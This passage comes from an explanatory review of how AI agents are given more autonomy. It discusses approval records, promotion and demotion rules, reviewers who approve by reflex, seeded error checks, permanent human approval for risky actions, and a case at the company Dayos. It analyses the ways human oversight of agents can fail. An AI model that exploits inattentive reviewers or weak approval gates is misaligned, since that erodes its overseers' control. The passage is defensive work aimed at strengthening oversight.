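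Jarmak also explains that the records must be separate because hundreds of clean service restarts are no evidence that an agent can safely replace passwords and access keys, where a mistake could lock people out of the recovery system. Reviewers' edits matter too, since a reviewer might approve every database query only after correcting which customer's data it would read. The approval rate would be 100%, even though the agent would make the same mistake every time if it acted alone. The agent also needs to be reassessed after a change of model version or instructions, because the old record describes a different system.

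For some actions, Jarmak would keep human approval permanently. Ruling out a rare but serious failure may take more trials than the agent will ever have, so even a perfect record couldn't justify more autonomy. Priya C's article also makes approval permanent for actions such as deleting production data or changing security settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run computations, reports a similar policy in use. Agents can read logs and edit a user's project files freely, but must always ask before submitting a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The platform's developers have not yet let agents take any system-changing action on full autopilot.

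*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives an explicit promotion rule. An agent moves up a level in a skill if humans correct it less often than they did three review periods earlier, the correction rate is below a set limit, and a human authorizes the move. If a validated automatic measure of quality is available, enough of the agent's work must also pass it. Demotion is automatic when corrections become too frequent or the agent meets work too unlike what it has seen.

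An operator who gradually stops checking would satisfy both conditions on corrections and would never correct often enough to trigger a demotion. As with gated exploration, the person who authorizes the promotion may also be the one whose care is in doubt. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this weakness and recommend regular seeded checks. These should be part of the rule, because without them or a good independent measure of quality, a low correction rate could mean either a competent agent or an inattentive reviewer.

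*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* goes further by changing an agent's official level when approval is only a formality. It defines five tiers, from T0 to T4. At T2, a human approves every important action, while at T3 the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain. If the logs show that reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3 even if its settings require approval at every step. For an agent to stay at T2, reviewers should take time over their answers and sometimes edit or reject its proposals.

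This fits the failure formula, since (1 − c)·b approaches 1 − c as *b* approaches 1. T3 may even be too generous for an agent whose operator approves everything. T4, where the agent acts alone, requires software that blocks actions outside set limits and a tested way to fail safely, and a system that relied on human approval may have neither. However, rejections and edits also become rare when an agent is very good, so the owner needs to seed errors to avoid reclassifying a good agent with a careful reviewer.

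Srivastava likewise gives human oversight no credit as a safeguard until someone has measured it with seeded errors at a realistic workload. All this advice seems sensible, but none of these publications tests whether following it leads to better promotions. Srivastava acknowledges this limitation in *R-BED*, and the pilot study by Weber and Taneja measured the quality of an agent's writing instead.

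### The cost of too much caution

Strict rules can also hold back good robots. Suppose an owner requires 2,995 trials without a failure to show that a robot's failure rate is below 0.1%. A robot with a failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once and missing its promotion. A rule this strict may be acceptable for moving money, but it makes little sense for labeling support tickets, where anyone can undo a mistake in seconds.

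Overestimating an operator's care is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, as with β, but underestimating it has drawbacks too. In the cost example, if a bad action did 10 units of harm instead of 30, the perfect operator would prevent 0.5 units of harm per action at a cost of 1. The good robot should then act alone, and further approval requests would waste the operator's time.

Frequent requests for approval may make the operator less careful. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma in which too many requests lead people to approve by reflex and too few allow irreversible damage. It recommends automatically blocking dangerous actions and allowing low-risk ones, and sending only the rest to a human.

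Letting a robot take routine actions without approval could make a system safer if the operator then judges the risky ones better. In an invented example, an operator gets 200 requests a day. Of these, 180 are routine, with one in 1,000 bad, and 20 are risky, with one in ten bad. If the operator is tired and approves 80% of bad actions, about 1.7 go ahead each day. If routine actions no longer need approval and the operator, with only 20 requests to read, approves 20% of bad actions, the total falls to about 0.6 a day, although 90% of the robot's actions now go ahead unchecked. If all bad actions are equally harmful, the change reduces harm as long as the operator's false-approval rate falls from 80% to below 78%.

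According to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the software company Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Every two weeks, a reviewer audits a sample of the requests the agent handled alone. This takes much less attention than approving each one, and Dayos keeps getting evidence about the agent's mistakes after giving it more autonomy.
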